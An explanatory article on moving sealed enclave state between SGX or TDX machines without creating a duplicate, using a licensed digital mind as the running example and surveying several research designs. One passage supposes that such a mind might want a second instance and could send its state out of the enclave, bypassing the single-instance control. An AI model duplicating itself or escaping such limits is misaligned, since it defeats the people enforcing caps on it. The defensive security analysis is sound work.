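# Moving sealed enclave state between machines without leaving a duplicate

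## What does it mean to move sealed state rather than copy it?

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that keep a program's memory secret from whoever owns and operates the machine. Intel and AMD build these features into server processors, and cloud customers rely on them to run sensitive code on someone else's hardware. Operators often move running programs between machines to balance load or free a server for repair, and the standard method is to copy the program and then delete the original. An extra copy is harmless for many programs, but for some it defeats the purpose of the protection.

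Suppose M is a digital mind, meaning a program (such as an emulated brain or an AI system) whose running somebody regards as the activity of a mind. M's licence allows one running instance, and the operator wants to move M from machine A to machine B. The licensor, and quite possibly M, wants assurance that exactly one M will exist afterwards.

### What the hardware protects, and from whom

The host is the operator's software, which starts programs, schedules them and moves them between machines. People who design confidential computing systems assume the host may be hostile. In *Secure Live Migration of SGX Enclaves on Untrusted Cloud*, Gu, Hua and colleagues assume an attacker with administrator rights over the whole system and physical access to the hardware. They trust only the processor's protection mechanism and the code that runs under it.

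An enclave is a protected region of an application's memory. With Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the processor blocks all software outside the enclave, including the operating system, from accessing it, and encrypts the enclave's contents in main memory. This leaves only the processor and the enclave's own code in the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold.

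Confidential virtual machines extend the same kind of protection to a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Intel calls each protected virtual machine a trust domain. In the TDX base specification, Intel (2025) describes encryption engines at every memory controller, each with a table of keys. The host assigns a table entry to each trust domain but cannot access the key. Intel software called the TDX module enforces these rules, so the trusted computing base includes both the module and the processor.

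Remote attestation gives an owner evidence of what is running on a machine they cannot see into. While the host builds an enclave, the processor computes a digest of the enclave's layout and contents. A special-purpose enclave then signs a statement containing that digest, using a key that traces back to the processor's maker. The owner sends the program its secrets only after checking the signature. The owner can learn from a valid signature what code runs on what hardware, but not how many other machines are running the same code.

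Sealing means encrypting data under a key that only a given enclave on a given processor can derive. A program can then leave its data on an untrusted disk and read it again after a restart. TDX offers trust domains a similar service, with a key that depends on the platform and on the trust domain's measured code and configuration. Intel states that these sealing keys are "not migratable". By default, a trust domain that is allowed to migrate may not use them. If its configuration permits them, the same request returns a different key after a migration.

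M's memory and M's sealed files therefore both exist outside the processor only as ciphertext, and the keys belong to machine A. The term "sealed state" covers both the memory and the files.

### Ordinary migration is copying followed by deletion

*Live Migration of Virtual Machines* (Clark, Fraser and colleagues, 2005) describes how to move a virtual machine without this protection from machine A to machine B. B first reserves room. In the next stage, called pre-copy, A sends all of the virtual machine's memory while it keeps running, then repeatedly sends the pages that changed during the previous round. When little is left to send, A suspends the virtual machine and sends the remaining pages and the processor state. B confirms that it has a consistent image, A acknowledges, and B starts the virtual machine. Clark and colleagues moved a busy web server this way with an interruption of 210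 milliseconds, and a Quake 3 game server with one of 60 milliseconds.

Just before the confirmation, each machine holds a complete suspended copy. After it, Clark and colleagues write, A "may now discard the original VM". Nothing in the procedure checks that A does so, because the design aims to keep a consistent image on at least one machine at all times, so that the original can resume on A after any failure. With an honest operator this priority is sensible, since losing a server is a serious problem and a leftover suspended image does no damage. Operators also clone virtual machines deliberately when load rises, as Gu and colleagues point out.

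Ordinary copying fails at the first step for sealed state because the host cannot read it. The host can make the processor move an SGX enclave's pages to ordinary memory, as operating systems do when protected memory runs short, but the processor encrypts them under a unique key that never leaves it. The host can copy the encrypted pages to another machine, but that machine cannot load them. The processor also keeps some data about a running enclave that no software can access, including the enclave's own code.

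A component inside the protected boundary has to take part in the move. On the source machine, A, it must decrypt the state and encrypt it again under a transport key. On the destination, B, a protected counterpart that also holds the transport key must decrypt the state and load it under B's own keys. Intel's *TDX Module TD Migration Spec* (2025) follows this pattern. The source's memory encryption keys stay on the source, the private state crosses the network under short-lived session keys, and the destination generates fresh memory keys for that state.

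When state could never leave the processor, nobody could clone a running enclave, so no protocol was needed to prevent it. Once state is allowed to leave, a dishonest operator can try to migrate it twice, or migrate it once and keep running the original. The migration protocol therefore has to prevent the cloning that the hardware used to prevent by default.

### Why anyone would care about a second instance

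Gu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mail server in an enclave. A client drafts a message to a list of friends, deletes one of them, Eve, and then sends the message. Suppose the operator migrates the enclave after the client writes the draft but keeps the source running. The source receives the deletion and acknowledges it. The operator then routes the send command to the destination, where Eve is still on the list, so Eve gets the message even though the client saw a correct acknowledgement before each new step. This is a fork, in which two running instances continue from the same earlier state.

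Another example is a server that raises an alarm after three wrong passwords. An operator who can create thousands of instances gets three guesses from each. The operator can do just as well with one instance by restoring it to an earlier state after every third failure. Restarting a program from an old state as if it were the latest is called rollback.

The password case applies quite directly to M. If M refused a request, an operator with a spare M could reword the request and try it on an instance with no memory of the first attempt. The operator could also put the second M to work and keep the proceeds. Whoever enforces the cap, whether a licensor, a regulator or someone appointed to look after M's interests, has reason to worry about both.

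Such a duplicate would also be hard to detect, because the encryption that stops the operator from reading M's memory also stops an inspector. Attestation at launch gives the enforcer some control, since M gets its secrets only after someone has approved that particular start. But a fork made in transit needs no second launch, so there is no second request to refuse. The enforcer couldn't rely on M to report the fork either, because Intel notes that a trust domain is not directly aware of its own migration. An enforcer who wants to maintain the cap therefore has to secure the transfer itself.

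### Three conditions for a move

A transfer of M from A to B counts as a move if it meets three conditions:

1. Before a certain step, the commit point, only A can run M.
2. After the commit point, only B can run M.
3. At no time can both run M.

A suspended image on A counts as an M that A can run if the host could wake it again, even if nobody ever does. By this standard, the ordinary procedure fails the second condition until A deletes its image, and nobody outside A can tell when that happens.

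The third condition is needed because, in practice, the commit point is not a single instant for both machines. A loses the ability to run M at time *a*, and B gains it at time *b*, through separate events in different places. Avoiding a duplicate requires *a* ≤ *b*, while ensuring that at least one machine can always run M requires *b* ≤ *a*. Meeting both requirements means *a* = *b* exactly, which no exchange of messages over an unreliable network can guarantee.

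"Exactly one instance" thus combines two demands, at most one and at least one, and a designer has to decide which to give up when something goes wrong. The three conditions cover only the first demand. They specify which machines are excluded but don't guarantee that the remaining machine will run M. A design that prioritizes "at most one" ensures that A has stopped before B may start, which creates a blackout, an interval in which M runs on neither machine. The blackout is normally short, but if B never starts, M is lost unless the protocol has a safe way to give A its permission back.

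Clark and colleagues made the opposite choice, which was right for a web server. For someone enforcing a cap, "at most one" is the only requirement, so losing M in transit breaks no limit. Hardware can do little to prevent that loss anyway, because a hostile operator can always switch the machines off. Gu and colleagues list a single restored instance among the properties a secure migration must have, but they leave denial of service out of their threat model. For example, they exclude the case where an operating system resumes only three of a virtual machine's four enclaves.

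### The encrypted bytes that stay behind

All traffic between A and B passes through the host, which can store every byte. It may have a legitimate reason to do so. Intel describes a source host that keeps a copy of each encrypted page until the destination confirms the import, in case it has to resend the page. After that, the host no longer needs the copy, but no mechanism forces the host to delete it.

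No mechanism could prove the deletion either. Broadbent and Islam (2019) explain why in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* by contrasting a digital ciphertext with a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without having had the key has demonstrably given up its contents, but someone who returns or erases a ciphertext may have kept a copy, which they can decrypt once they get the key.

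Quantum information behaves differently, because in general nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme the sender prepares a string of qubits, each of which encodes a random bit in one of two measurement bases. The bits in one basis, after hashing, help to mask the message. The bits in the other basis serve as checks. To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit in the check basis and reports the results, which are ordinary classical bits. The sender compares the report with the check bits. The recipient does not know which positions are which, and measuring a masking qubit in the check basis destroys the bit it carried. For *n* qubits the security proof uses the relation

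$$H_{\min}(X \mid E) + H_{\max}(Z \mid Z') \ge n$$

up to a small probability of failure. The second term measures how far the recipient's report *Z′* falls short of determining the correct check-basis results *Z*. The first measures how uncertain a cheater remains about the results *X* in the masking basis, given whatever quantum memory *E* the cheater has kept. A report good enough to pass makes the second term small, and the first must then be large. The key has to stay secret until the recipient has handed in the report. A cheater who had the key earlier could read the message and still produce a valid proof of deletion.

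The original scheme needs a private key and can be used only once. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the idea to public-key encryption and classical communication, with a quantum cloud server as a possible application. According to *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022), Bartusek and Khurana later built schemes in which even an adversary with unlimited computing power cannot recover the message after a successful deletion. None of these schemes helps M today, because the network cards and disks between A and B handle ordinary bits, which the host can copy any number of times.

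"No duplicate" therefore has to mean that no second party holds a key that opens the state and no second machine will run it, even if other copies of M's bytes exist. Both conditions depend on trusted code to destroy or guard the transport keys and to keep the M on A stopped permanently. Attestation lets the enforcer check which code is running, but it doesn't affect the stored ciphertext, which is harmless only as long as no attacker obtains the keys or breaks the cipher. An operator who had recorded the whole transfer and obtained the session key ten years later could decrypt M as it was when it left A.

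## How can an SGX enclave send its memory away and disable itself?

Intel never gave SGX processors an instruction for moving a running enclave to another machine, so researchers had to put the whole migration procedure into the enclave's own software, including the step that stops the original from running again. In *Toward Live Migration of SGX-Enabled Virtual Machines*, Park, Park and colleagues (2016) described the problem and outlined some new instructions, but built nothing. A year later, Gu and colleagues published a working design for virtual machines with SGX enclaves inside them, which they called the first study of the subject. Cloud providers have since turned to confidential virtual machines, so this work is now mostly of historical interest, but it still shows how far a program can disable itself without help from the processor.

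### What a secure migration has to preserve

Gu and colleagues list six properties:

1. State confidentiality: nobody can read the enclave's state during the migration.
2. State integrity: nobody can tamper with it.
3. State consistency: the enclave produces a consistent checkpoint, a stored image of its memory and execution context from which the destination restarts it.
4. State continuity: the migration does not take the enclave back to an earlier state.
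5. Single instance: only one enclave instance comes out of the migration.
6. Minimal trusted computing base: the procedure trusts no software except the code inside the enclave.

They also want migration to work without the owner, who would otherwise have to approve every move.

Continuity and single instance matter most for M's licence. The mail-server fork violates both, since two servers run at once and one of them works from an outdated list. An operator who stops M and restarts it from last week's checkpoint violates only continuity, while one who starts a second M from a current checkpoint violates only single instance.

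### Copying a state that really existed

The host cannot read the enclave, so Gu and colleagues' development kit automatically adds a control thread inside it. When a migration begins, this thread reads all the memory the enclave uses, computes a hash of it, and encrypts both under a random migration key. It writes the result to ordinary memory, and the host sends it to the destination.

The enclave's other threads, the worker threads, must not change anything while the control thread is reading. A program normally relies on the operating system to pause its threads, but here the operating system may be hostile. Suppose bank account A holds 5,000, account B is empty, and a worker thread is moving the 5,000 from A to B. The operating system reports that it has paused the worker but lets it keep running. The control thread copies account A before the withdrawal and account B after the deposit.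 The checkpoint then contains 10,000, although the two accounts never held more than 5,000 between them. For an emulated brain, the equivalent would be a checkpoint with half the neurons one time step ahead of the rest, a state that M was never in.

Two-phase checkpointing removes the need to trust the operating system. In the first phase, the control thread sets a global flag inside the enclave. Every worker thread checks this flag when it enters the enclave. If the flag is set, the worker marks itself as spinning and enters a loop that changes no memory. The enclave's exception handler also checks the flag, so a worker already inside enters the loop at its next interruption. The second phase starts only when every worker is either spinning or outside the enclave. The control thread reads the workers' markers from protected memory, so a false report from the operating system has no effect.

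For each thread, the processor counts how many interrupted contexts it has saved, and no software, including the control thread, can read or write that counter directly. A wrong value would make a thread continue from the wrong place. Gu and colleagues infer the value from the count the processor returns each time a thread enters the enclave, adding one if an interruption has since forced the thread out. On the destination machine, untrusted software outside the enclave must recreate the value by repeatedly entering the enclave and triggering interruptions. The control thread there checks the result before letting any thread resume.

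### Releasing the key

The host on machine B builds a new enclave from the same program image. Most of the image is encrypted, so at first the new enclave can run only the part that handles migration. The control thread on machine A uses remote attestation to check that the new enclave is running the right code on a genuine processor. At an ordinary launch, the owner would make this check.

B's enclave also has to verify that the messages come from the real M. The program image contains an unencrypted public key and the matching private key, which is encrypted. The owner gave A's enclave the decrypted private key when the enclave first launched, so A's enclave can sign its messages and B's enclave can check the signatures.

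The two enclaves then set up a secure channel with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a standard way to derive a shared secret over a connection that others can read. A dishonest operator could prepare ten new enclaves on ten machines, and all of them would pass attestation. The control thread on A therefore completes the exchange with only one enclave, however many requests arrive.

The control thread sends the migration key after the host has transferred everything else. Until then B has only ciphertext it cannot decrypt, so sending the key is the commit point. A's worker threads have been spinning since the first phase, and once the key is sent, the control thread never clears the global flag, so they spin forever. Gu and colleagues call this self-destroy, although M's memory can stay intact on A until the host removes the enclave. A therefore stops running M before B can start it.

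If the operator cancels the migration before the commit point, for instance because the network fails, the control thread deletes the migration key. The host may keep the encrypted checkpoint, but no key for it exists any more, and M can safely continue on A. After the commit point this remedy is gone, and if the message with the key gets lost, M has nowhere to run. (Gu and colleagues treat checkpoints for a later restart separately and require a key from the owner for them.)

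An optimization in the same paper weakens this order. Remote attestation takes at least two network round trips, which would add to the downtime. Gu and colleagues therefore let an "agent enclave" on B receive the migration key in advance and pass it on locally when the virtual machine arrives. They say this guarantees the same security. But if the operator cancels after the agent has the key, deleting A's copy no longer makes the checkpoint unreadable. The agent would then have to discard its copy too. If the migration goes ahead, the agent would have to give the key to only one enclave. The paper doesn't state either rule.

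### How much the single-instance guarantee depends on software

The processor supports self-destroy only indirectly, but its protections make a software flag much stronger against a hostile host than it may sound. Its attestation covers the migration library, and it prevents the host from writing to the global flag. It also stops the host from swapping out the memory page that holds the flag and later reloading an older version with the flag still clear. The processor gives each page that leaves protected memory a version number and rejects a page whose version doesn't match.

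But the processor has no record that the enclave has moved, and no SGX instruction marks the M on A as retired. The hardware still treats it as a valid enclave, and only the enclave's own code keeps its threads in a loop.

That code shares its memory with M. An attacker who exploits a bug in M before the migration might be able to read the migration key, or change the control thread's record of which channel it has opened. Gu and colleagues do not defend against enclaves that leak their own secrets, deliberately or through bugs. This exclusion is reasonable for a mail server, but a digital mind might want a second instance of itself. If it can run arbitrary code inside the enclave, it could send its state out without using the migration protocol. The enforcer would therefore want M to run inside an interpreter or emulator that gives it no direct access to the enclave's memory. An emulated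 brain would probably run this way anyway.

Attestation isn't enough either, because a program image that releases its key twice can also pass attestation, under its own digest. The enforcer has to examine the code and approve one particular digest. Gu and colleagues support their design with informal reasoning, not a formal proof. Park, Park and colleagues (2019) note in *eMotion* that the source code was not available to them.

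The experiments measured speed rather than security. Gu and colleagues used two Dell laptops and a virtual machine with 2 GB of memory, and ran each experiment 50 times. The enclaves contained small image-compression or encryption programs. With 64 enclaves, total migration time was 4.7% longer and downtime 3 milliseconds longer than when the same programs ran outside enclaves. In a separate test, an enclave took about 255 microseconds to produce a 20 KB checkpoint, with most of that time spent on encryption.

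So the extra bookkeeping adds little overhead. But 64 enclaves of that size would hold only about 1.3 MB in total, and M would be far larger. The experiments also don't test an attempted fork or a migration cancelled halfway, so only the argument supports the single-instance property.

### Why large enclaves need another method

In this design the enclave stands still from the moment its threads start to spin until B has restored the whole checkpoint. The usual name for this is stop-and-copy. For an enclave of *S* bytes and a network that carries *R* bytes per second, the downtime is roughly

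$$T_{\text{down}} \approx t_{\text{save}} + \frac{S}{R} + t_{\text{initialize}} + t_{\text{restore}}$$

The transfer term *S*/*R* dominates for large enclaves, and saving and restoring take longer too when there is more memory to process.

The downtime hardly mattered for early SGX processors, which offered 92 MB of usable protected memory. Later server processors support up to 512 GB. In *ConstMig*, the revised version of a 2023 paper, Kumar, Panda and Sarangi measured about 8 seconds to migrate a 1 GB enclave by stop-and-copy and about 160 seconds for 20 GB. Their machines were connected at one gigabit per second, and sending a gigabyte at that speed takes at least 8 seconds. At that rate, a 512 GB enclave would be down for more than an hour. A faster network would shorten the downtime, but it would still grow with the size of the enclave.

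The usual remedy is pre-copy, which requires a record of the pages the program has written to since the previous round of copying. Operating systems normally get this record from "dirty bits", which the processor sets in the page tables. Earlier researchers found that an older desktop processor set these bits for enclave pages, but Kumar and colleagues found that recent Xeon servers do not.

They turned to post-copy, which starts the program on the destination first and sends most of its memory afterwards. But if the restarted enclave accesses a page that hasn't arrived, SGX supplies a new page full of zeros, and the program carries on with wrong data. Linux has a mechanism for intercepting such accesses and fetching the missing page, but it doesn't work for enclave memory.

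ConstMig therefore places the encrypted pages in a buffer outside the enclave, where the Linux mechanism does work. For a page with contents *P* at address *V*, a library inside the source enclave produces

$$C = \mathrm{Enc}_{K}\big(P \,\|\, H(P \,\|\, V)\big)$$

where *K* is the migration key, *H* is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. Because the hash covers the address, the host can't pass off one page as another. The library on the destination also keeps a list of restored pages and aborts if any page comes up for restoration twice.

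The enclave still has to wait for a missing page instead of reading zeros. Kumar and colleagues tried two ways to ensure this. One changes how the operating system handles page faults. The other uses a compiler to insert a check before each use of dynamically allocated memory. The compiler method was faster during a migration, by 35% for 4 KB of data and 93% for 4 MB. Its checks slow the program by 0.1% to 0.6% when no migration is under way.

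The first version of *Managing Large Enclaves in a Data Center* (Kumar and Sarangi, 2023) reported 98% less downtime for a 20 GB test program and 90–96% less for a set of applications. The revised version reports 77–96% less for applications, compared with MigSGX, an earlier stop-and-copy system. The total transfer time doesn't shrink in the same way, and the program may run slowly while it waits for pages. One machine-learning program fetched 12,308 pages on demand. Kumar and colleagues put each fetch at 4 to 10 microseconds, which is hard to reconcile with their gigabit network, where a 4 KB page needs about 33 microseconds just to cross the link. The host can also see the order in which the enclave requests its pages, which reveals something about what the program is doing.

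With stop-and-copy, B already has the complete ciphertext at the commit point, when the key arrives. But ConstMig uses post-copy, so M starts on B while most of its memory is still on A, and a crash of either machine can destroy M. The source erases its pages and shuts down only after it has saved everything. This leaves less behind than Gu and colleagues' method, which keeps threads spinning.

Kumar and colleagues are inconsistent about when A may resume. One of their rules forbids it after A has sent the key, and they accept that a later failure loses the program on both machines. But their account of fault tolerance adds a confirmation from B, and A resumes if it doesn't receive this in time. A hostile host could withhold that message. They reply that the enclave on B would then be a fresh instance, because A sends it no data without the confirmation. In their general description, however,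 A encrypts the program's global variables and starts on the rest of its memory before it sends the key. If the software works in that order, the host could give B pages that B can decrypt while A keeps running, which would be at least a partial fork. For someone enforcing a cap on M, stop-and-copy may be the better choice despite its longer blackout.

### Instructions that Intel did not build

Several researchers proposed moving part of this work into the processor. eMotion, by Park and colleagues, defines three new instructions. Migration enclaves on the two machines attest each other and agree on a master key. EPUTKEY stores this key in a processor register, ESE encrypts an enclave page for transfer, and ESL loads the page on the other machine. The host could then migrate any enclave, even one without a migration library, and copy pages while the enclave was running. On a software emulator,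 exporting a 616-page enclave took 6.69 milliseconds and loading it took 4.31 milliseconds.

This would make migration easier, but none of the three instructions stops the source enclave, so it could keep running as a duplicate. Park and colleagues leave forks and rollbacks out of their threat model because they say customers can detect them by other means.

The instructions that Gu and colleagues suggest at the end of their paper come closer to what M's enforcer needs. EMIGRATE would make an enclave non-executable and block all access to its memory before the processor exported any pages, so stopping the enclave would no longer depend on M's code. On the destination, EMIGRATEDONE would check the complete state and make the enclave runnable. Gu and colleagues don't explain how the source could become runnable again after a cancelled migration, or what would keep the exported pages from being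 loaded on two destinations. The enclaves that share the migration keys would presumably have to prevent that double loading, so part of the guarantee would again depend on software.

Intel also worked on the problem. A patent application by Rozas, McKeen and colleagues (2017), *Platform Migration of Secure Enclaves*, describes a processor with migratable keys, and a patent by Rozas, Alexandrovich and colleagues (2020) covers instructions for suspending and resuming an enclave's migration. According to Kumar and colleagues, SGX still has no hardware support for migration. eMotion and ConstMig don't handle sealed files. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues, 2018) presents a separate method for those.

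Intel has since dropped SGX from its desktop processors but kept it in servers. Kumar and colleagues report that Intel plans to support it up to the Xeon 7 generation, which Tom's Hardware expects in 2027. Cloud machines with SGX don't necessarily offer migration. Microsoft, for example, lists live migration as "Not Supported" for its DCsv3 series. Hardware makers have instead put their migration features into confidential virtual machines. Nakatsuka, Ozturk and colleagues (2022) name AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX among the systems with announced native migration support.

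## What happens to the sealed files and counters left on the old machine?

Gu and colleagues' self-destroy step leaves M's threads spinning on A forever, but this disables only the M in A's memory. M may also have left a sealed file on A's disk. If the operator closes the spinning program and restarts it, the new enclave can unseal that file and continue from the saved state.

Enclaves need sealed files because SGX destroys an enclave's memory whenever the application closes or crashes, or the machine hibernates or shuts down. An enclave that has to survive a power cut must save its important data beforehand. M would need to save its mental state and probably the secrets its owner supplied at the first launch, so that it could restart without asking anyone for them.

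Sealing hides the file's contents and exposes any tampering, but it doesn't show whether the file is the latest one. To let enclaves check this, SGX originally offered monotonic counters, which are protected numbers that can only increase. Each enclave could have up to 256, and the machine's hardware and firmware held them. Before saving, M increments a counter and writes the new value into the file as a version number. After a restart, M accepts a file only if its version number equals the counter's current value.

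Alder and colleagues refer to the sealed files and counters together as the enclave's persistent state. They describe two attacks that are possible when a migration moves the memory but leaves this state behind.

### Two attacks on a move that carries only memory

The first attack produces a fork:

1. The operator starts M on A and announces a shutdown. M creates a counter on A, raises it to 1 and seals its state in a file with version number 1. The operator restarts M from this file.
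2. The operator migrates M's memory to B. M carries on there, and whenever it saves a file it uses a new counter on B. The counter on A stays at 1.
3. The operator closes the stopped program on A and restarts it with the old file. The version number and A's counter are both 1, so M accepts the file.

M now runs on both machines, and the copy on A has no state from after the first save. Alder and colleagues point out that Gu and colleagues don't state whether the flag that stops M's threads is also saved to disk. If it exists only in memory, the restart clears it. If M does save it, the attack fails, but M can never move back to A, because a legitimate return would look the same as the attack. That would seriously restrict an operator who empties machines one at a time for repairs.

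The enforcer could also block this fork by keeping one essential secret out of the file and supplying it at every start. But then M couldn't recover from a power cut until the enforcer responded.

The second attack is a rollback, and it requires a file that M can open on both machines. Suppose M gets its file key from a key service on the network instead of from the processor. M saves versions 1 to 4 on A, and the operator keeps a copy of version 1. The operator then migrates M to B, where M has no counter yet, and announces a shutdown. In response, M creates a counter on B, raises it to 1 and saves its current state as version 1. The operator restarts M with the copy of version 1 from A. The file's version number matches the counter on B, so M accepts the file and loses everything that happened since its first save on A.

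Only one M exists at a time here, so the operator hasn't broken the cap. But Alder and colleagues note that a repeatable rollback can achieve the same result as a fork, as in the password example.

Alder and colleagues give the examples of Teechan and Hybster, two published systems they consider secure on a fixed machine but insecure if someone made them movable without moving the counters. Teechan lets enclaves pay each other in cryptocurrency with single messages, and Hybster uses counters inside an enclave to keep copies of a service consistent. Both depend on nobody being able to restart an enclave from an old state.

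### Moving the key and the counters

The repair has two parts. A migration library, built into M's program, replaces SGX's standard functions for sealing and counting. A migration enclave on each machine, inside a management virtual machine that never moves, transfers the library's data between machines. When the operator sets up a machine, it gives that machine's migration enclave a key or certificate, so that M can move only to machines the operator has authorized. This keeps outsiders from capturing M, but it doesn't restrict the operator much, because the operator can authorize any machine with a genuine SGX processor.

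The library makes sealed files portable by generating a single 128-bit sealing key of its own and using it for everything M seals. It stores this key on A in a small separate file, sealed under A's processor key. In a migration, only the library's sealing key has to pass from enclave to enclave, and the host can copy M's files without re-encrypting them. M can still use ordinary SGX sealing for data that should stay on A.

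Nobody can copy a hardware counter in this way. The library on B could create a new counter and increment it until it reached the old value, but SGX platforms usually limit how fast a program can do that. The library therefore adds an offset to the hardware reading:

$$v = o + h$$

Here *v* is the value that M sees, *h* is the reading of the hardware counter on the current machine, and *o* is the offset, which starts at zero. When M moves from A to B, the library sets

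$$o_B = o_A + h_A, \qquad h_B = 0$$

If enclave M has saved 40 versions on machine A, it arrives on machine B with an offset of 40 and a new hardware counter at zero. Its next save becomes version 41. An old file with version number 1 no longer matches anything on B, so the rollback attack fails.

The order of the steps prevents the fork. The application first notifies M of the move. The library verifies that the migration enclave on the same machine is genuine, then deletes all of M's hardware counters on A. It hands over the sealing key and the counter values only after it receives confirmation that the counters are gone. The migration enclave on A attests its counterpart on B, checks the operator's certificate and sends the data over an encrypted channel. On B, the migration enclave passes the data only to an enclave whose code digest matches that of M on A. Once the library on B confirms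 receipt, the migration enclave on A deletes its copy.

Deleting the counters is therefore the commit point. After that, A should no longer be able to run M, and M does not run anywhere until B has the data.

Alder and colleagues ran each operation 1,000 times. Incrementing a counter took 12.3% longer than with the standard function, and reading one was not measurably slower. Sealing was slightly faster, because the library already has its key and doesn't need to request one from the processor. A migration added 0.47 seconds to the time taken to move the virtual machine. The library has 940 lines of code and the migration enclave has 217, few enough for an enforcer to have someone check every line.

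The 0.47 seconds doesn't include copying M's files, which would take far longer for a digital mind. The design also doesn't move running memory, so M has to save everything it needs, stop, and restart on B from the file. Alder and colleagues couldn't add Gu and colleagues' method for moving memory, partly because that method wasn't designed for Intel's standard development kit.

### What stops A from starting M again

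The library's file on A contains a flag that marks M as frozen. If this flag is set when M starts, the library will not operate. But the host stores the file, so it can supply an older copy in which the flag is still clear.

Deleting the counters is meant to catch this. The older copy identifies M's counters by their SGX identifiers, which each include a random part, so nobody can delete a counter and recreate it under the same identifier with a lower value. When the restarted M tries to read its counter, it gets an error, whatever offset the old file contains. If M later moves back to A, it brings its current values and uses new counters, so a legitimate return no longer looks like an attack.

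This improves on a flag in memory because the change to A's hardware survives a restart, but M's code still has to act on the error. A's processor will still derive the key to the library's file, which still contains the sealing key for everything else. If M loaded its old state before checking the counter, or responded to the error by creating a new counter, it would run on both machines. Alder and colleagues assume the enclave's code is honest and handles the error properly.

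Programmers often get this wrong. In *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs* (2021), Jangid, Chen and colleagues modelled three open-source SGX applications with Tamarin, a tool that searches for sequences of events that break a stated rule. They found one flaw in the handling of counters, one in global variables and one in sealed data, and confirmed that an attacker could exploit them. They chose the applications as examples of known types of flaw, so the result doesn't measure how common such flaws are, but they report finding similar problems in many other programs.

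Alder and colleagues support their design with arguments, not a formal proof, and the design appears to leave at least two openings. The first involves the library's earliest file, which contains the sealing key but dates from before M created any counter. Suppose the operator keeps this file and, after M has moved to B, uses it to start an empty M on A. The file has no frozen flag and refers to no deleted counter that would cause an error. The operator announces a shutdown, and M creates a new counter and raises it to 1. M's program refers to counters by short index numbers that the library assigns, so the new counter would probably get the same number as the old one. M's first saved state, which is also version 1, would then match the new counter.

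The paper doesn't discuss this case. The library could probably prevent it by creating its own counter before writing its first file, and checking at every start that the counter still exists. Alder and colleagues mention as an advantage that the library needs no counter of its own.

Failed transfers create the other opening for a duplicate. If a transfer fails, the migration enclave on A keeps the data until the operator resolves the problem or chooses another destination. Alder and colleagues also say it sends the data to only one machine. But a hostile host could let the data reach B, block B's confirmation, and then ask for a transfer to a third machine. The paper doesn't explain how the migration enclave would distinguish this from a real failure. To be safe, it would have to refuse any other destination once the data had left for B, even if B then broke down and M was lost.

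*Reliable migration of WebAssembly enclaves* (Geisler and Gunn, 2022), a research poster, proposes a fair exchange protocol for this problem. The two machines would settle which one continues, and the source would resume if the exchange failed. The poster doesn't specify the protocol.

### Servers no longer have these counters

Alder and colleagues' protection depends on hardware counters that Intel has since withdrawn from the machines where M would most likely run. In a support article last reviewed in August 2021, Intel states that enclaves on server hardware have no Platform Services Enclave, the component through which programs reached the counters. Intel also removed the counters from all Linux platforms, starting with version 2.9 of its SGX development kit. They remained available on Windows 10, but only on older machines, because Intel later dropped SGX from desktop processors.

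A user on Intel's support forum asked why Intel had dropped the counters. An Intel employee replied that they relied on the Converged Security and Management Engine, a separate controller that ships with desktop and laptop platforms but not with servers. Servers were the biggest market for SGX, so Intel dropped the feature everywhere. The employee agreed that this was a market decision, not a response to a security flaw. The employee also said that no platform supports the counters any more, which contradicts the Windows exception in Intel's articles.

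Intel didn't provide an equivalent. According to Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, some cloud providers use the counters in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip on the machine, and some use a remote source of trusted time. In the article, Intel tells developers to reach these sources through the untrusted part of the application. A hostile host could then return a false value unless the enclave can check that the reply is recent and comes from the chip or the server. The forum employee acknowledged that SGX never had a secure path to a TPM. For trusted time, the same employee suggested an encrypted connection from inside the enclave to a server the developer trusts, and noted that this could work for counters too.

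A remote counter isn't tied to A or B, so nobody would have to move or delete it during migration. M would have to advance the counter on arrival at B, before doing anything else, because otherwise the latest file on A would still match it. The enforcer could run the server that hosts the counter, but M's restarts would then depend on that server being available. Spreading the counter over several machines would reduce this dependence.

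In *SRX*, Andrade, Silva and Correia rejected using a counter server because users would have to trust another party to always supply the latest data. They suggest that Intel, which SGX users already trust, could offer a central counter service for all SGX machines. Their system lets a group of computers open each other's sealed files so that a user can recover, for example, a password collection after losing a laptop. This sharing would also let M's operator start a copy of M on every computer in the group. The system deliberately has no rollback protection, since restoring old versions is one of its purposes.

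Newer processors have not solved the general problem. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration* (2025) notes that hardware protections still focus on moving whole containers or virtual machines and don't deal with application state bound to one machine's sealing keys.

### Leaving the key with a third party

Two other designs keep the migration key outside the source and destination enclaves. *TEEnder* (Guerreiro, Moura and Silva, 2020) uses hardware security modules (HSMs), which are tamper-resistant devices that generate and store keys. These keys encrypt the enclave's data for the move and decrypt it afterwards. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that this is safer than earlier methods because it doesn't depend on remote attestation, in which other researchers had found vulnerabilities. They also report faster migration for large enclaves and for several migrations at once.

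For M, this means trusting the HSM and whoever administers it. If the operator administers it, the enforcer gains little. An HSM can control who opens M's encrypted state, but holding the key doesn't let it detect whether the M on A has stopped. M's code or another trusted component still has to determine that the source is finished. If the HSM fails after that point, nobody can open M's state until someone restores the key. A second HSM with the same key would solve this, but the operator could use each HSM to start one M unless the two share a record of what they have already decrypted.

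Nakatsuka, Ozturk and colleagues (2022), in *CTR*, object that ordinary cloud servers don't have HSMs, and that HSMs slow migration down. They instead use a software "migration key service", which can itself be an enclave on the source, the destination or a third machine. A library inside M encrypts M's state and blocks M from resuming on A before it releases the encrypted state. M and the service attest each other, and M gives the service the key. Later the service attests the new enclave on B and releases the key only to that enclave. The two M enclaves don't have to run at the same time, so M could even be saved before a restart for a security update and restored on the same machine afterward.

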